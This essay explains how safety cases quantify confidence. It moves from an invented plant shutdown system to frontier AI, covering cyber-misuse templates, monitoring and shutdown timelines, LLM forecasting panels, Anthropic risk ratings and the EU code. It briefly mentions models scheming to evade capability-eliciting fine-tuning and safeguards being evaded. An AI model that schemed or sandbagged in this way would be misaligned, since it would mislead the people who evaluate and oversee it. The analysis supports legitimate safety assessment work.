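- Claim and confidence. We are at least 89 percent confident that the pfd is no more than 1 in 1,000. This comes from 90 percent confidence in the hardware limit and 99.1 percent in the software limit, and we added the doubts.
- If we are wrong. We assume a pfd of up to 0.005 for the hardware and 0.1 for the software.
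- Acceptance. The risk exceeds the owner's limit of 1 in 2,500 a year. The plant should not start until it has an independent relief valve that fails at most once in ten demands. The operator's risk would then be at most about 1 in 11,000 a year.
- Judgements behind the figure. An assessor is 95 percent confident that the simulator is realistic. We are 90 percent confident that the doubts about testing and static analysis are independent. We also judge that no kind of demand the tests could have missed makes up more than a tenth of the total, and that one missed shutdown in ten would kill the operator.
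- Doubts without numbers. The hazard study may have missed a cause of excess pressure that develops too fast for the system to stop. The static analysis left six warnings that two engineers reviewed by hand. We consider these concerns minor and few enough to manage.
- Immediate review. The owner will stop the process and review this statement after any missed or late shutdown. A stuck valve, a kind of demand that the tests left out, or a serious fault in the same controller elsewhere also requires a review.
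- Planned review. The owner will review the statement before any change to the software, sensors or process, after any year with more than eight demands, and in any case after 20 real demands.

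## Apply the steps to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A company that releases one has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as the owner of the invented plant did. It can follow the same steps, but most are much harder to apply to a frontier model.

### Where the steps become harder

Buhl and colleagues illustrate a top claim for a frontier model by treating the risk as unacceptable if the model has a probability of 1 in 10 million a year or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Readers can see what limit the developer is promising to meet, but nobody could show from experience that the model meets it. By the calculation used for the shutdown system, 95 percent confidence would require 30 million years without such an event.

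Confidence in an argument would also have to be extremely high. Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident in the claim and thinks the yearly probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the claim is false. The two-case formula then gives a bound of about 1 in 20,000 a year, 500 times the limit. To keep the contribution from doubt within the limit, the developer would need 99.99 percent confidence.

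People cause part of the harm from frontier AI. At the plant, the pressure rises whether or not the software has a weakness, but somebody who wants help with a weapon will look for a weakness in the model's safeguards, try again after each refusal and perhaps tell others what worked. A filter that blocks 99.9 percent of the harmful requests in a test set may block almost none from a person who has found the right wording. The risk also depends on how many people try and what they could have done without the model, and testing the model can't establish either.

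Companies have some records of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how often misuse occurs, and the report leaves out misuse that nobody noticed. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the cases involved the company's most capable models.

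No standard fills these gaps. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that developers of cars and aircraft can look up how much rigour a given risk requires, whereas developers of frontier AI have to decide this for themselves. Some companies use their own safety levels, which look like SILs. But a SIL follows from a required reduction in risk, while Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have depended on what a model can do, so an ASL doesn't imply a target failure rate.

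### A cyber safety case with a seven-day limit

Steve Barrett and colleagues, who wrote that study for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, tried to work out how confident anyone could be in an existing safety case template for cyber misuse. The template uses an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on the claims that the model would not help attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

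Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part with invented details. The company detects any new kind of attack within one day, revises its safety case within five days and takes the model offline within one more, for a total of seven days. No new kind of attack has so far caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and the argument rests on the assumption that this will also hold for attacks that use AI.

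They don't present this as a strong argument, and they raise two defeaters themselves. Some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, and managers might not follow the shutdown procedure when under pressure to keep the product running. The claim about past damage also covers only losses from the day of detection onward, so it leaves out any damage the attackers did before then.

To show how the arithmetic works, they assigned these hypothetical confidences:

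| Step | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence applies in practice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They also put their confidence that the three steps follow each other without delay at 0.8. Multiplying all seven confidences gives 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

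Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 percent confidence in this small part of the case. Each of the seven figures would have to be about 99.3 percent, whichever of the two rules they used. A case with 100 such elements would need about 99.95 percent for each. These figures would be hardest to justify for forecasts about people, such as whether executives would switch off a product within a day.

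Both rules may be too strict here. The same staff and budget may support all three steps, so doubts about the steps may be related. The seven-day claim could also be true even if one of its parts is false, because a team that revises the safety case in three days could make up for slow detection. But if the claim does need all seven elements, no rule can justify confidence above 0.6, the lowest of the seven figures, so improving detection would help more than improving the formula.

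The numbers were more useful for deciding what to investigate first. Refuting the objection about slow detection would raise the overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the one about the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 0.20. The study also proposes a priority score, which adds this gain in confidence to the probability that the objection is correct, then divides the sum by the effort needed to investigate it. The detection objection scores 1.38 and the shutdown objection 0.85. The gain contributes little to these scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 without it. A team that cares most about confidence in the top claim would have to give the gain more weight.

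Inability arguments about cyber misuse have become harder to make since then. In its September 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released. The developer of such a model has to rely mainly on safeguards, and therefore on assumptions about the people who will try to get around them.

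### Panels of models and panels of people

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they ran a Delphi exercise with language models. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and divided 40 roles among them, such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The exercise ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. In calculating the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed little between rounds.

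They first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, though its probabilities were less extreme. It also tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

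The panel then judged eight defeaters of the cyber safety case and gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent. These included the objections that cyber risks may outpace monitoring (71 percent), that developers have reasons not to shut a model down (67 percent), and that attackers' own data may undermine the evaluation (73 percent). The panel gave only 19 percent to the eighth, the objection that models might scheme to get around the fine-tuning testers use to bring out their abilities. Over ten repetitions, the results typically varied by 4 to 7 points.

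Barrett and colleagues value this repeatability because an outsider can run the exercise again and check the result. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Unlike Cooke's method, this one rewards consistency, even though an expert can be consistent and wrong. The 100 test questions also can't show whether the panel can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. A newer model might forecast better, but copies of it would still share their errors. The study suggests combining models with human experts.

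Human panels have estimated some of the gravest risks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. Participants estimated the yearly probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, first as things stood and then if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if a model could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, that estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

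Taken at face value, the increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. The increase is 120,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, although that limit applies to one model and the experts' estimate covers the whole world. A developer could use such estimates to set a limit for each model, but would first have to decide how much of the total risk its own model may contribute.

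The survey also provided an unplanned check on its experts. Most of them didn't expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests found that a model released in April 2025 already did. A reviewer applying Cooke's method would be unlikely to give them a top score for calibration, although the error doesn't prove their risk estimates wrong.

Experts and forecasters can also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 percent. The participants spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for persuading others, but the two groups hardly moved closer together. A safety case that used these estimates should give its result for each figure, and it would need a separate argument to relate the risk from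 all AI up to 2100 to the risk from one product.

### What to tell the executives

The people who decide on a release may have little technical training. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a diagram with at least four separate ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far independent experts agree, and the numerical confidence. Numerical confidence is low in their mock-up for the cyber case. They think it could well be low in practice too, and that executives would be right to ask why.

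They also advise defining the words in the top claim. For example, "unacceptable risk" could mean more than an X percent chance of losing over Y billion dollars. A curve showing the probability of each level of damage would give more information than a single figure, although they couldn't produce such a curve in their own analysis. They prefer to state the chance of harm rather than the chance of no harm, because patients are more willing to accept a drug with "a 90 percent chance of no side effects" than one with "a 10 percent chance of side effects". The developer should then test the diagram on its intended readers, without the diagram's designers taking part.

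An evaluator can add a signed statement that explains why the judgement is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence would have changed their mind. Unlike a diagram, this makes somebody answerable for the conclusion. Executives would still need to know how severe the harm could be if the claim were false.

### "Very low but not negligible"

The developers' own reports usually describe the remaining risk in words. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers all the company's models, with most of the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable at the time. Three of its four ratings concern what the model can do or what people might do with it:

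| Threat | Rating | What Anthropic tested | What Anthropic judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates research and speeds up progress dangerously | "Very low" | Long software engineering tasks, which the model did to a high standard | The model is far from automating research fully |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Knowledge of biology and chemistry, and whether testers could get past the filters | The safeguards are enough to keep the risk this low |
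| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The model's capabilities, which Anthropic continues to monitor | The model couldn't yet help such groups, or help novices enough |

The tests for automated research and known weapons show strong abilities, so the reassuring part of the argument comes from judgement. Anthropic also expected the automated research tests to stop being informative as models improved.

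The ratings have no figures, and the company uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, without a threshold. Somebody could call a yearly risk of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million "very low". If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the first risk would mean 10,000 expected deaths a year and the second would mean ten.

Anthropic set out to assess both the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. Readers need both, since the added risk can be small only because other companies sell similar models. To justify accepting the risks, the company argued that they were low and that the benefits of continuing its work outweighed them. HSE objects to relying only on a comparison of risks and benefits because it sets no upper limit on risk, and that objection applies here too.

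METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support the "very low" rating, and criticises the rigour of the argument and the interpretation of some results. The rating could still be correct, but a weak argument gives decision-makers less reason to rely on it. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of review, in which outsiders try to find flaws. They cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found might launch by accident.

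A later disclosure also weakened the support for the rating on known weapons. That rating relied partly on classifiers, filters that block dangerous answers as the model produces them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers were therefore off for part of the traffic when Anthropic published the February rating, and no test of how well they work could have revealed this. The gap doesn't show that anybody got help with a weapon.

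### When a label changes

A label can change for several reasons, and a reader can't tell from the label alone which one applies. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low", and explained that recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain. The change is reasonable, because more doubt means more expected risk under the two-case formula. But a reader who saw only the new label might think the company had measured more dangerous behaviour. The February wording for new weapons was more informative because it mentioned the uncertainty separately.

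Mistakes in a label are also easy to miss. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card, which had described the same risk as "low" while the main text described it as "very low". A calculation in the card would have let a reader work out which was right.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a company can combine labels. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all its behaviour. It supports this with four claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two using "somewhat unlikely". If "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35 percent, the doubts about the four lines of evidence multiply to about 0.5 percent, provided they are independent. If all four claims depend on the same evidence, the doubt stays at 20 percent. "Very unlikely" fits 0.5 percent much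 better, so the label depends on how independent the lines of evidence are.

The same edition has sections on new thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing its ratings with February's therefore has to check whether the thresholds changed as well as the model. The commentator Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers events only up to 15 July. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review but had not.

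Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace or greatly speed up expert researchers working on new weapons. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed this conclusion, knew of no new automated test of that ability since May 2026, when Anthropic introduced one on designing RNA sequences. MCNAIR asked for new tests, more trials with people and independent risk assessments. Trials with people would help most with the part of the assessment that now depends on Anthropic's judgement, because they can compare what a team achieves with and without the model.

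### How the EU code defines acceptable risk

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

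A company that signs this chapter has to write down and justify how it will decide that a systemic risk is acceptable. It normally defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on the model's capabilities, and includes at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a lower tier might be the ability to help novices make known agents, and a higher tier the ability to help experts design new ones. The company can add other measures, such as estimates of the risk, or use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

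The company then has to judge each risk and the overall risk, and leave a safety margin that allows for users who improve the model after release, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to reduce it, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model.

Like the draft risk management standard for the AI Act, the code requires the company to set criteria but gives no figure for an acceptable risk. It also lets the company choose the size of the margin. Tiers describe what the model can do rather than how large the risk is. Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case has to justify the thresholds in a company's framework as well as show that the model stays below them. Without that justification, the company has shown only that it followed its own rules.

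### Templates and their critics

Several groups have proposed templates, partly so that developers don't have to invent the whole argument each time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, which include experiments, expert opinion, formal methods and operational data. A real case can use several of these at once. The paper also offers patterns for common problems, such as updating a case when the model changes, and applies its approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

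Older methods don't carry over directly to frontier AI. Engineers specify an aircraft's control system before they build it, but developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. Often there is no correct answer to test against, so the argument becomes a comparison, for instance that an AI system that evaluates tenders is no worse than the officials who used to do it. To support that claim, someone would first have to measure how often the officials were wrong, and Lee and colleagues note that many of the older systems used in such comparisons were never formally certified. If a company builds on another firm's model, that model may also change without notice.

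Sorting evidence into families helps a reviewer see what kinds are missing. It doesn't show how strong any of the evidence is, and two developers could fill in the same template with very different levels of risk.

Critics from safety-critical industries think much of the work on frontier AI uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan object that these cases mostly concern release. The developer tests a finished model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. For a model, those decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data.

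The critics also fault the cyber template for linking evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough. When Barrett and colleagues supplied an argument for this claim, its weaknesses became easy to see. The critics also object to a proposal that reviewers should read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They report that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. This is harder to accept as a general objection, because people who write safety cases are so prone to confirmation bias.

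*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli and other safety researchers, offers an alternative from the critics' own field. The developer's argument should be balanced (considering safety together with other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness), integrated (connecting the technical argument to the people and setting around the system) and grounded (building on established safety practice). The approach covers both narrow and general-purpose systems. It suits a hospital that uses a frontier model to summarise patients' notes, because the hospital knows its staff, its patients and what an error could do, whereas the company that sells the model to millions of people for any purpose has no single setting to analyse.

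The critics have a strong point about development. A model that never learned how to make a weapon is safer than one that has learned to refuse, because a clever request can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. Filtering the training data may therefore reduce the risk more than tests before release would show. But aviation also has millions of flights that show how well its methods work, and frontier AI has no comparable record. In the example safety case from Feakins and colleagues, filtering reduces harmful answers "by X%", and most of the other results are placeholders too. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier models. A developer who followed their advice would have a more complete argument, but would still have to find out how much filtering reduces harmful answers.

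Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues cite, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a safety case has bad effects on how people reason. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about who writes the safety case and when. Greenblatt's worry is reasonable if a team starts writing after managers have chosen a release date, but a safety case started before training can still change which data the developers use and which tests they run.
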